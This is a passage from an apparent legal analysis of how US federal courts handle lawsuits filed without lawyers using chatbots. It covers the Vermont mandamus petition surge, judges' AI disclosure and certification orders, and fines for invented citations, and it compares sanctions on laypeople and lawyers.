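Courts faced much the same question over ghostwriting, in which a lawyer secretly drafts papers that a client files as a pro se litigant. In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), the Tenth Circuit criticized a lawyer who had done this, partly because the client got both professional help and a lenient reading. The Second Circuit was more tolerant in *In re Liu* (2011) and declined to discipline a lawyer for ghostwriting immigration petitions. The American Bar Association had argued in a 2007 ethics opinion that this double advantage hardly exists, because a judge will notice good help and have little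 to forgive, while bad help gains the client nothing.

The Second Circuit has also tied leniency to the person's experience. In *Tracy v. Freshwater* (2010), it held that a lawyer who sues on his own behalf ordinarily gets no special leniency, and that a layperson who knows the procedure well may get less than a beginner. By that reasoning, a judge would look at what the plaintiff understands, not how well the complaint is written, and would still treat a first-time litigant who pasted in a chatbot's answer as a beginner.

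To give AI-written complaints less leniency, judges would also have to decide which complaints AI wrote. Detectors are a poor basis for that decision because their results can depend heavily on their settings. Plaintiffs who admitted using a chatbot would be the easiest to penalize.

A further reason to apply the rule in full is that a chatbot can choose the wrong law. Suppose the warehouse worker's chatbot produces a fluent complaint under the federal law against age discrimination, but everything she describes concerns her religion. If she had written a muddled letter, the judge would have looked for the right law. A judge who accepts the polished complaint's label may test it only as an age claim and dismiss it. Reading it charitably puts little burden on the employer, because she must still supply the facts.

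### The Vermont petitions

The best-known example of mass-produced pro se filing comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont, one of the smaller federal courts. Pro se cases there averaged about 45 a year before 2022. Shah and Levy count 307 in fiscal year 2023, 1,121 in 2024 and 1,018 in 2025. The court's website lists four district judges and one magistrate judge, which works out to about 280 pro se cases per district judge in 2024, up from about 11 before 2022.

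Nearly all of the growth came from immigrants who had waited a long time for a decision from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles green cards and citizenship applications. They asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a duty. The order would require the agency to decide an application, but not to approve it.

A guide on Reddit explains how to do this cheaply. Its author had Microsoft Copilot draft the petition, then paid a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to improve it. The $405 filing fee brought the total to $555. Xha Cha (2025) says in *Filing Mandamus Pro Se*, a post on an immigration forum, that most lawyers charge $5,000 to $8,000. In *Filing a USCIS Mandamus Case Pro Se*, on the same forum, a user called "greencard better be green" answers questions about suing without a lawyer with a step-by-step account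 of how it was done.

The Reddit guide dates from December 2024, more than two months after the busiest year of the Vermont surge ended, so it did not start the surge. Shah and Levy say online groups had been sharing instructions, including advice to use AI, since 2023. They do not measure how many of the Vermont petitions contain AI text.

Some petitions over immigration delays are mass-produced in an older way, with materials from a shared service. Pro Se Pro (2024), a South Carolina company, said in a public-records lawsuit against USCIS that it supplies U visa applicants with materials for suing the agency without a lawyer. U visas are for crime victims who help the police. Vermont's dockets also suggest a shared service. PacerMonitor (2025), a website that republishes court dockets, lists at least five people who sued USCIS there between February and May 2025 and gave the same suite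 in Dover, Delaware, as their address. Two of the complaints reached the docket 38 minutes apart on 5 May. The address may only be a mail-forwarding service, but it seems unlikely that these plaintiffs were strangers who each used a chatbot independently.

Shah and Levy point to Vermont's fast docket and permissive venue rules to explain why someone with a Delaware address would sue there. People can sue a federal agency where it or its officer resides, where a substantial part of the events took place or, unless the case concerns land, where they themselves live. Many U visa applicants have a real connection to Vermont because the immigration agency's Vermont Service Center has broad responsibility for crime survivors' applications, according to Vermont Law and Graduate School. Someone whose green card application was pending at an office in another state would have a weaker argument for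 suing in Vermont.

The federal court in Washington, D.C., has transferred such cases to other courts. Papers filed at the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) cite two rulings from May 2021 in which a judge on the Washington court transferred suits against U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, whose headquarters had moved to Maryland. A transfer does not always save the courts work. One man sued in Washington over his delayed citizenship application, and his case was transferred to Florida, where the court dismissed it. His petition to the Supreme Court lists six related proceedings, including an appeal and an attempt to disqualify a judge.

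In the available Vermont records, the court treated the petitions as ordinary lawsuits. In one suit over work permits for U visa applicants (ruling published by FindLaw), the government asked the court to dismiss for lack of jurisdiction and did not raise venue in that motion. In the four Delaware-address cases from April and May, the clerk issued summonses, the documents that bring a defendant into a case, on the day each complaint appeared on the docket. The entries list no fee-waiver applications, so the plaintiffs probably paid the filing fee, and no law required anyone to screen their complaints first.

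All five cases went to the same judge, Geoffrey Crawford. Five cases are too few to prove that the court has a policy of assigning these petitions to one judge, but such a policy would make sense, because a judge who has worked out whether the court can hear one petition can reuse most of the analysis for the next.

The petitions may also have created less work than one would expect from their number. The case from February ended after 85 days, when the two sides agreed to dismiss it. Its docket had three entries, while an average pro se case before AI had about 17 in its first 180 days. The docket doesn't include a reason for the agreement, but suits of this kind often end because the agency finally makes its decision. According to the forum post, a petition will similarly make the agency "look your direction". If many of the other petitions ended this way, Vermont's enormous increase in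 cases brought a much smaller increase in judicial work.

Other petitions raise difficult legal questions, as in *Harshkumar Patel v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The plaintiff, who says he was the victim of an armed robbery, had bought his template from Pro Se Pro. USCIS argued that the template raised concerns about practicing law without a license, that a Nebraska court had already dismissed the same case, and that Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of delay. The plaintiff did not respond, so the judge had to evaluate these arguments without a rebuttal.

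The judge found that the Nebraska ruling barred one of the plaintiff's three claims, which concerned a preliminary decision on his application. The other two concerned a waiting list, which exists because Congress allows only 10,000 U visas a year. Under the agency's regulation, eligible applicants "must be placed" on that list. The judge concluded that the agency had no discretion to withhold a place, so a court could review the delay. Even the government's lawyers called the case law on such claims "a tangled web". A hurried reader could easily have recognized the template, seen the Nebraska dismissal and dismissed all three claims.

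### Two kinds of mistake

Screening can go wrong in two ways: the court can dismiss a real claim, or it can let a hopeless one reach the defendant.

Judges discover the second mistake within a few months. A plaintiff who has paid the fee has 90 days to deliver the complaint to the defendant. A private defendant then usually has 21 days to respond, and a federal agency has 60. If the claim is hopeless, the defendant's lawyers will file a motion to dismiss that shows the judge the problem. The defendant will have paid for that motion, or may have settled because settling was cheaper.

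A wrongful dismissal comes to light only if the plaintiff amends the complaint, asks the judge to reconsider, or appeals. Courts have corrected such dismissals in suits over visa delays. Justia's *Garcia v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2022) summarizes a Sixth Circuit decision that reversed a trial judge's dismissal because U visa applicants had stated enough facts about the delay in placing them on the waiting list. Winston's *Federal Judge Revives Pro Bono Lawsuit Against the Department of Homeland Security* (2025) describes how, in January 2025, a Michigan judge reversed her own dismissal of a suit over delayed work permits, which let a proposed class of 170,000 U visa applicants go forward. Winston, a large law firm, represented those plaintiffs for free.

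A warehouse worker whose complaint the court dismisses has no such firm behind her. She may take the order as proof that she had no case, particularly if a chatbot had assured her that she did. If the court was wrong and she gives up, the error will go undiscovered.

A busy court will therefore hear more about hopeless cases it let through than about good ones it dismissed, and may become too strict without noticing. Chatbots could partly correct this by helping people amend or appeal, though they will also help people with hopeless claims do the same. A second reader could check more directly by reviewing a random sample of dismissed complaints, including those whose filers took no further action.

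## Telling litigants what they may do with AI

A court can try to prevent bad filings by telling people what they may do with a chatbot and what they must check. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on AI-drafted filings in 2023. National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reports that hundreds of state and federal judges had issued orders or guidance by November 2025. Some of these apply to a whole district, as a local rule or a notice on the court's website, while others apply only to one judge's cases.

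These instructions all build on Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, which applies to people with and without lawyers. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. A judge can penalize a violation whether or not AI was involved.

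### What the rules ask of a layperson

If the warehouse worker asks ChatGPT to draft her response to her employer's motion to dismiss, what she must do next depends on the district and often on the judge.

In some districts, litigants without a lawyer have no new duty. The Middle District of Georgia's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a short notice to pro se parties, urges caution and quotes Rule 11. If a litigant then cites an invented case, the judge can point out that the court had warned them. The District of Connecticut's *Notice to Counsel and Litigants Regarding AI-Assisted Research* (2025) announces a "no-tolerance policy" for briefs that invent or badly misstate the law, with or without AI, but leaves room for a reasonable excuse.

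Other courts explicitly require verification. The Eastern District of Texas' *General Order Amending Local Rules* (2025) requires litigants to check any computer-generated content. The Southern District of Iowa's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* imposes the same duty, and requires litigants to disclose their use of AI only if a judge orders it in their case. The worker would have to find each case that ChatGPT cited, read it and make sure that it supports her argument. The Northern District of California explains these steps in a list of questions and answers for people without lawyers, and suggests looking on court websites, in public law libraries and in research databases. A beginner would learn more from it than from most court rules on AI, which require verification without explaining how to do it.

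Some judges also require litigants to disclose their use of AI. Under Chief Judge Scott Palk's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* in the Western District of Oklahoma, litigants must name the tool in the document and certify that they have checked whatever it drafted. In the Southern District of Ohio, Judge James Graham's *Standing Order on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, requiring a separate declaration that lists, by page, section or paragraph, the content prepared with AI's help. A litigant who used ChatGPT to revise every paragraph must list them all.

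A third approach is to require a signed statement on every filing, even one written without AI. In Colorado, Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025) requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate. If they used AI, they must certify that a human reviewed its text and that the citations are real. Judge Berger in Jacksonville adopted much of the same wording in the Middle District of Florida's *In re Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both judges may strike a filing that lacks the certificate without considering its arguments, but Wang lets the person file it again, while Berger may refuse. If a judge struck the worker's response and did not let her refile it, her employer's motion to dismiss could go unopposed.

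Judge Moe, who sits in Orlando, wrote the most demanding certificate for a single case, in the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each filing must include one of two set texts, one for filings prepared with AI and the other for filings prepared without it. Both are more than 200 words long and must be copied exactly and signed under penalty of perjury. The parties also had ten days to withdraw their earlier filings or vouch for them.

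A few judges ban AI outright. In *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, Judge Christopher Boyko of the Northern District of Ohio forbids lawyers and pro se parties in his cases to use AI in preparing any filing. Under that order, the worker would not have been allowed to ask ChatGPT for a draft. She would also have to tell the court immediately if she discovered that her employer's lawyers had used AI.

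| Rule | Date | Duty | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle District of Georgia | Undated | Be cautious | Rule 11 penalties, up to dismissal |
| Eastern District of Texas, local rule | In effect 1 December 2025 | Verify AI content | Rule 11 penalties |
| Palk, Western District of Oklahoma | Undated | Name the tool and certify accuracy | Unspecified sanctions |
| Graham, Southern District of Ohio | 21 October 2025 | Declare the tool and the passages, certify accuracy | Rule 11 penalties |
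| Wang, Colorado | In effect 1 December 2025 | Certify use or non-use on every filing | Filing struck, with permission to refile |
| Berger, Middle District of Florida | 2 April 2026 | Certify use or non-use on every filing | Filing struck; dismissal for repeated failures |
| Moe, Middle District of Florida, one case | 27 May 2026 | Copy a set certificate under penalty of perjury | Filing struck; possible criminal referral if false |
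| Boyko, Northern District of Ohio | Undated | Use no AI | Filing struck, fines, contempt or dismissal |

In 2023 the Eastern District of Missouri barred self-represented people from drafting filings with generative AI, but it has since retreated from that ban. Bloomberg Law's *Missouri AI Rules Could Impede Access to Justice* counted at least 22 court rules on AI at the time and found no other that singled out self-represented people. A milder notice followed in September 2024, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such rules. The court's current page, *Self-Represented Litigants (SRL)*, says only that people are responsible for what they file, including any part that AI generated.

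### How many courts require a certificate

The available counts do not support Shah and Levy's claim, made in a footnote without a source, that "most district courts now require attorneys to certify whether AI was used".

By February 2024, about 2% of the more than 1,600 district and magistrate judges had issued standing orders on AI, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. The number has grown a great deal since then. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* lists 145 entries that require disclosure or verification, 357 that advise caution and 5 that prohibit AI, but it covers both state and federal courts and includes rulings in individual cases. It also groups duties to check citations with duties to disclose AI use, so some of the 145 may not require a certificate.

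*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) drew its survey sample from a total of 1,738 federal judges. If each of the 145 entries came from a different federal judge, they would represent about one judge in twelve. This estimate is rough because some entries cover several judges or a whole district, and others come from state courts.

A count by district would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published one. The districts whose rules are easy to find mostly do not fit the claim. Southern Iowa requires no disclosure. Eastern Virginia has no district-wide requirement, according to Mondaq's *Evolving Guidance on AI in EDVA Filings*, and its judges issue orders in particular cases. The Southern District of Texas' *In re Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025) cautions against filing unchecked AI drafts. The court in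 eastern Missouri asks for no certificate, but Husch Blackwell's *Navigating the New Frontier* reports that one of its judges, Joshua Divine, does.

Shah and Levy may have mistaken individual judges' rules for those of whole courts. Many districts probably have at least one judge who requires a certificate, but a typical filing can still contain no statement about AI.

### What a special rule adds to Rule 11

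Warning litigants about AI errors makes a later penalty fairer. The American Bar Association told lawyers in 2024 to review AI output carefully, but Pierga (2026) points out in *GPT, Esquire* that this ethics guidance does not apply to people who represent themselves. Rule 11 requires only an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, and someone who has never heard that chatbots invent cases might reasonably trust a citation that looks genuine. A litigant can hardly make that argument after the court has warned her. In January 2026, the Seventh Circuit reminded pro se litigants that "[a]ccuracy and honesty matter."

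Disclosure, by contrast, is meant to show the court's staff where to look. A staff attorney with one of Graham's declarations could start with the passages that ChatGPT wrote. This saves less time than it seems to, because people who hide their use of AI are unlikely to check their work most carefully, and the staff would have to look up the citations in their filings too. Disclosure could sometimes help the plaintiff, because a judge who knows that a chatbot chose the worker's legal theory may be more willing to look for a better one in her facts.

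Disclosing AI use could also count against a litigant. A reader who has just spent an afternoon looking up cases that turned out to be invented may distrust the next filing with "ChatGPT" on its first page, even if the litigant checked every line. There seems to be no research on how often that happens, but the risk falls only on litigants who follow the rule and disclose.

Hessert, a pro se plaintiff in Colorado, argued that Wang's order compelled him to speak, denied him due process and equal protection, and intruded on his work product, meaning his private preparation for the case. Wang rejected all of these objections in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) agrees with her, noting that courts already make people certify how long a brief is and that they delivered papers to the other side.

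The practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that another certificate may add only paperwork if Rule 11 already makes the signer responsible. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his own order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The Fifth Circuit considered a certificate for lawyers and decided against it. An early critique, *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* (2023), objected that such orders were inconsistent and too broad, and could discourage self-represented people from using AI that would help them reach the courts. In New York's state courts, a rule in effect since June 2026 lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to verify the result, according to LexBlog's *NY New Rules Artificial Intelligence and the Law*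 (2026).

Inconsistent rules are a particular problem for people who go to court once in their lives. Yeary (2026) reports that Judge Newman, who like Graham sits in the Southern District of Ohio, prohibits AI in the preparation of any filing. The worker could therefore file a properly declared ChatGPT draft before Graham but would break the rules by filing it before Newman. Under the Eastern District of Texas' *Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Judge Marcia Crone requires a certificate in addition to the local rule. The filer must certify, among other things, that using AI did not disclose confidential or privileged information to an unauthorized party. A layperson who pasted her personnel file into a chatbot may not know whether she can sign that certificate.

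The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* argues for court-wide rules instead of individual orders. The case for such rules is strong, at least for pro se litigants, because a single notice explaining how to check a citation would give them fair warning without making them search for each judge's preferences. Judges have less to gain from asking which tool someone used, because an invented case is useless regardless of its source.

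### How the rules go wrong

Many people will never see the rule. A plaintiff writes her complaint before the court assigns a judge, so she cannot know which judge's standing order will apply. Even after the assignment, she has to find the judge's page on the court's website and recognize that the order covers her. Wang's order covers pro se litigants, but both of its sample certificates are written for "undersigned counsel", and one has counsel certify that the client agreed to the use of AI, so she would have to write her own version. Moe's order provides fixed text to copy, but she could lose the filing over a small copying error.

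An AI disclosure rule may not cover the filing at issue. In 2024, a judge in the Northern District of Texas held that the district's rule applied only to briefs. A pro se plaintiff therefore could not have broken it even if he had used AI for his amended complaint, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024). His contract claim against a credit union survived the motion to dismiss.

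Litigants may also sign false certificates, though documented cases are hard to find. One reason may be that judges can seldom disprove a statement that someone did not use AI, because detectors are too unreliable. A statement that the signer has read every cited case, which Moe's certificate for AI-assisted filings requires, is easier to test because it is false if any of those cases does not exist. Even then, the signer may not have lied, because a chatbot asked for the full text of an invented decision can invent that too.

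Loosely worded orders cause trouble for honest people. A standing order from the Northern District of Georgia (2025) requires lawyers and pro se parties to disclose AI used "in any capacity" to prepare a document, which, read literally, includes a grammar checker. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many orders confuse AI in general with generative AI, the kind that writes text.

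Exemptions for search engines only partly solve this. Moe exempts the "traditional" use of Google, but Google now often puts an AI-written summary above its results, and her order leaves unclear whether reading one counts as traditional use. She tells people who are unsure to choose the certificate that discloses AI. Boyko exempts information from Google or Bing, which could mean the worker may rely on Google's AI summary but not on the same sentences from ChatGPT.

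Exemptions for professional tools can favor the side with more money. A June 2024 order in the Western District of North Carolina bars AI from research for court filings, except for AI built into Westlaw, Lexis and similar services, according to Ropes & Gray. Law firms subscribe to these services, but most individuals do not. Under such an order, an employer's lawyers could use Westlaw's AI to research a question, but a worker suing without a lawyer could not use a free chatbot to research the same question. Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker* raises the same concern about litigants who lack access to those platforms.

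### Whether the rules reduce errors

No study seems to have tested whether any of these rules makes filings more accurate. The nearest thing to evidence comes from a federal court in eastern Texas, and it is discouraging. In 2023 the court adopted an AI rule as a warning, under a heading about pro se litigants. When the judges amended it in 2025, they said that "despite this warning" they had seen a growing number of filings by people who had not checked the AI's work. They extended the rule to everyone and made its wording more specific, hoping that people would notice it.

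That experience shows that a warning alone was not enough. Without the rule, though, the court might have seen even more bad filings, because AI use grew quickly over those two years. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes the same pattern among lawyers, who have more training and more to lose.

People may also read the rule, try to follow it and fail. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. They can check that a case exists in a few minutes on a free website, but deciding whether it supports an argument takes some legal skill, which the people who most need a chatbot are less likely to have.

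Courts usually assign cases at random among the judges in a division, so a researcher could test whether requiring certificates reduces citation errors by comparing filings before judges who require them with filings before colleagues who do not. The researcher would have to check the citations in a random sample of filings from both groups rather than count the errors that judges report, because a judge who cares enough to write an order may also look harder for violations. The sample would have to exclude initial complaints, which people write before they know who their judge will be.

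## Checking citations and deciding whether to punish false ones

Warnings and certificates have not kept invented cases out of court filings, so the other side's lawyers and the court's staff still have to look up the citations. A judge must then decide whether a person who trusted a chatbot deserves a penalty.

### How lawyers and judges find a false citation

A citation tells the reader where to find a decision. In "599 F.2d 154", the first number is the volume, "F.2d" is the series and the last number is the page. To check a citation, a law clerk types it into a legal database. If an unrelated case comes up, the clerk should search for the parties' names, because the filer may have miscopied the citation of a real decision. If the case exists, the clerk must still read it, because chatbots also attribute invented quotations to real decisions.

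Thomas Dodds, an Oklahoma prisoner who appealed without a lawyer, gave that citation for a decision on criminal sentencing. In *Dodds v. Bridges* (2026), the Tenth Circuit found that it led to the middle of a pollution case between Illinois and Milwaukee. The state's lawyers had already pointed out this false citation and several others, and the court found one more.

When neither side has a lawyer, the court may have to do all the checking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *I've Seen Fake Cites on Both Sides Now* (2025) quotes a ruling by Elizabeth Stafford, a magistrate judge in Michigan, in a case where both sides had filed false citations. One was to a supposed Nevada decision dated 13 December 2013. Stafford found that the case number belonged to a different Nevada lawsuit, in which nobody had filed anything on that date.

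### What Rule 11 asks of a layperson

Whether an inquiry is reasonable under Rule 11 depends on the circumstances, which can include a lack of legal training. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 noted that judges have discretion to make allowances for people without lawyers. Notes to the 1993 revision list legal training and financial resources among the factors a judge may weigh in choosing a sanction. A sanction may be no heavier than needed to deter the filer and others in a similar position from doing the same. A judge can also find a violation and impose no sanction.

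If the other side wants a sanction, it must first give the filer a chance to fix the mistake. Suppose the warehouse worker's response to the motion to dismiss cites an invented case. Her employer's lawyers must send her their motion for sanctions and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If she withdraws or corrects her response in that time, they cannot file the motion. If she does nothing and they win the motion, the judge can order her to pay the legal fees that the false citation caused.

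A judge can also act without a motion by ordering the worker to show cause, or explain why she has not broken Rule 11. She is then not guaranteed 21 days to withdraw the paper, but the judge must issue the order before fining her, and any fine goes to the court, not to her employer. In the Second Circuit, under *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003), a judge who starts this process when it is too late to withdraw the paper must also find that she acted in bad faith.

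Courts also have an inherent power, independent of any rule, to punish abuse of their proceedings, but they must normally find bad faith before using it. This power matters most in the appeals courts, where Rule 11 does not apply. Those courts can also use their own rules, including one against frivolous appeals.

### The order to show cause and the answer

An opponent can start the process just by mentioning suspected fabrications in a brief. In *Geddes v. Loancare* (2026), a California case, the defendants alleged in a reply brief that the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had invented quotations. The magistrate judge then ordered her to respond.

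Frontier Airlines' lawyers did much the same in an appeal by Kusmin Amarsingh, who had sued the airline for discrimination after losing her seat on an overbooked flight. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) reports that the airline's lawyers wrote that they could not find several of the cases she cited. The judges also searched, could not find seven, and ordered her to explain. She replied that she had asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support an argument, and that it had made one up. The judges thanked her for her honesty but ordered her to pay Frontier $1,000. Amarsingh, who was representing herself, is a lawyer, and the judges also sent their order to the officials who regulate lawyers in Maryland, where she is licensed.

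Laypeople have given various answers. In the Seventh Circuit's *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department* (2026), Solomon Jones denied using AI and said that misattributed quotations "happen all of the time". The judges doubted him, partly because his brief was more neatly formatted than most pro se briefs, but they saw no need to settle the question. Dodds blamed "transcription errors" by whoever had typed his brief, and named the real cases he said he meant. The judges in his case read them, found that those cases did not support his argument either, and wrote that they "highly doubt" his explanation.

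Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, admitted that he had not checked the cases his chatbot gave him. According to the ruling quoted in EDRM's *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis* (2026), this admission was enough to prove that he had made no reasonable inquiry. Under Rule 11, a judge has to establish only that the filer did too little to check the filing, not that AI wrote it.

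Brownfield's honest answers thus proved the case against him, while Jones went unpunished even though the judges did not believe him. Different courts decided the two cases, and Jones had misquoted real decisions rather than citing fake ones. But judges who want honest answers have a reason to reduce the penalty for people who give them.

### From ignoring the citation to dismissing the case

The mildest response is to disregard the false citation and decide the case on the real law. The Seventh Circuit does this with most misstatements by people without lawyers, unless they seem deliberate. Damien Charlotin's database of cases involving false citations lists no sanction for *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO*, a 2025 decision from Tennessee in which a self-represented person had cited three invented cases. This approach takes little of the court's time, but the other side isn't compensated for the time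 it spent on the citations, and the filer may not learn that anything was wrong.

A judge can add a warning in a few sentences. The Tenth Circuit warned Kevin Biglow, who was appealing without a lawyer in a dispute with Dell, about apparent AI misuse in his reply brief and several motions. Dodds received a similar warning.

Judges can also strike the filing, which means the court disregards all of it. In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending* (2025), a Colorado case, the plaintiffs cited invented authority in their complaint, motions and responses. They argued that they had acted in good faith, according to Ropes & Gray, but Magistrate Judge Kathryn Starnella found a violation of Rule 11. According to the *ai sanction cases archive* (2025), a blog that collects these rulings, the court struck the filings, required a certification and referred the plaintiffs to a clinic for people without lawyers.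 The referral is the only response here that helps litigants with their next filing.

Judges often warn litigants before fining them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025) describes a Michigan case in which a tax-services company sued Paul Kimmel. Chief Judge Hala Jarbou warned Kimmel in August 2025 to verify his citations. She found more false ones in November, asked him to explain, and in December fined him $100 for each, a total of $2,900.

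Another Michigan judge used a rate of $200 per citation, which a magistrate judge had announced in advance. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reports that Michael Jarrus and his mother had to pay $300 each for three false citations between them. They later asked the judge to reconsider because they had little money, but Mealey's reports in *Judge Won’t Reconsider Sanctions For Pro Se Plaintiffs’ Misuse Of AI* (2026) that the judge refused. A set rate gives people fair notice but does not depend on what they can afford, and the Jarruses could have their case dismissed if they do not pay.

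An order to pay the other side's costs compensates whoever checked the citations. Federal examples involving laypeople are hard to find, and the closest involves Amarsingh, who is a lawyer. Brownfield's opponents asked for $7,000, but the judge fined him only $500, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). State courts have ordered laypeople to pay. In July 2026 an Arizona court made a man pay his sibling's legal fees in a dispute over their mother's estate because his brief contained six inaccurate citations, according to Mealey's *Arizona Court Hits Pro Se Appellant With Attorney Fees For AI Errors* (2026). A California appeals court issued a similar order against a married couple in August, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

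Dismissal is the harshest response, and judges have usually had reasons for it besides false citations. A Florida court dismissed Eliott Williamson's suit against two credit-reporting companies after he repeatedly ignored warnings about AI errors and breaches of the court's local rules, as Mealey's reports in *11th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Case For Repeated Errors, Fake Cites* (2026). An Ohio judge dismissed a disability benefits suit by a man who had also repeatedly failed to appear, fined him $1,500 and restricted his future filings, according to Mealey's in *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025). That dismissal was without prejudice, which generally leaves a plaintiff free to sue again.

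### Judge Kendall's fines

Virginia Kendall, chief judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in Chicago, fined Helen Allen $1,500 on 10 March 2026. Her order in *Allen v. Casper* (2026) shows how a false citation can end up in a long-running dispute.

Allen was a plumber and pipefitter at Ford's Chicago assembly plant and had sued the company for discrimination. In 2022 her lawyer, Cass Casper, filed a new version of her complaint that left out two claims. Allen fired him, and the judge let her put the claims back, but she lost the case in 2023. In August 2025, representing herself, she sued Casper for malpractice, saying he had dropped the claims without asking her.

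Casper moved to dismiss, and Allen filed a 112-page response. In it, she cited *Krause v. Meyers* for the rule that a lawyer commits malpractice by changing a client's claims without permission, which was what she needed to show. Kendall wrote that *Krause* "is not a real case". Allen also cited *Governmental Interinsurance Exchange v. Judge* to show that a lawyer can be liable for failing to gather evidence. Kendall wrote that there was no such case and that the page number led to a criminal case, *People v. Blake*. Kendall called this the second time Allen had submitted a fake case, but both citations were in the same response.

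The order contains no explanation from Allen about the citations, and it does not mention an order to show cause. If Kendall never issued one, Allen would have a good argument on appeal, because Rule 11 requires a judge to issue one before imposing a fine without a motion. Kendall noted that another judge had already sanctioned Allen in the Ford case, for an insulting email about a judge who was supervising settlement talks. Quoting an earlier decision, she added that "[c]arelessness, good faith, or ignorance are not an excuse".

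She did not explain how she arrived at $1,500 or discuss whether Allen could pay. For comparison, she listed three Indiana cases, one with a fine of $6,000 and two with recommended fines of $7,500 and $10,000. At least two of the cases concerned lawyers. Konnath (2026), in *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, reports that an Indiana judge later, in May, cut a lawyer's recommended fine from $7,500 to $2,000 in what appears to be the same $7,500 case.

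Kendall dismissed Allen's malpractice claim mainly because Casper's conduct had not caused Allen to lose against Ford, so the fine also did not decide the lawsuit.

Four weeks later, Kendall imposed a larger fine in *Obi v. Cook County* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026). Ifeoma Obi had asked Kendall to reconsider the dismissal of her suit. The defendants' lawyers identified 13 invented cases, quotations and statements of law in her motion, and Obi had attributed an invented sentence to Kendall's earlier order. Kendall had let at least 17 such errors pass in an earlier brief, but this time she struck the motion.

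The order puts Obi's fine at $9,750 in the body but $5,000 in the final paragraph. The lower figure is probably right, because The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a version that has $5,000 throughout. The higher figure may show how Kendall first calculated the fine, since it equals $750 for each of the 13 errors, and Allen's $1,500 equals $750 for each of her two citations. Kendall mentions no such rate in either order, so the match could be a coincidence.

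### How the fines compare with those on lawyers

Obi's $5,000 fine seems to be one of the largest a federal judge has imposed on a self-represented person for false citations. The largest sums lawyers have been ordered to pay are far higher, but much of that money covers the other side's legal fees.

A $109,700 order against lawyers in Oregon may have set a record, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* appears to describe the same case, in which the penalty for the false citations was $15,500. The rest was legal fees, which the judge divided between the lead lawyer and a local lawyer who had failed to take a meaningful part in the case.

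The Sixth Circuit punished two lawyers more heavily in March 2026. According to Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, they had not apologized but had challenged the clerk's authority to issue the order to show cause. But lawyers do not always pay more than laypeople. The Fifth Circuit (2026) fined Heather Hersh only $2,500, although it found she had not been forthcoming about her use of AI.

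| Filer | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Michael Jarrus and his mother, no lawyer | $300 each |
| Oscar Brownfield, no lawyer | $500 |
| Helen Allen, no lawyer | $1,500 |
| Paul Kimmel, no lawyer | $2,900 |
| Ifeoma Obi, no lawyer | $5,000 |
| Lawyer in Indiana | $2,000 |
| Heather Hersh, lawyer | $2,500 |
| Lawyers in Oregon | $15,500, plus about $94,000 in legal fees |
| Two lawyers in the Sixth Circuit | $45,000 each, plus $26,315 in legal fees |

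Penalties seem to depend heavily on which judge decides. Obi, who had repeated the offense but had no legal training, paid twice as much as Hersh, who had legal training and was evasive. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that in *Dec v. Mullin*, another Seventh Circuit case, a lawyer who cited two nonexistent cases received only a reprimand. The lawyer had at first denied using AI, then admitted copying the citations from another brief.

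### Leniency or firmness

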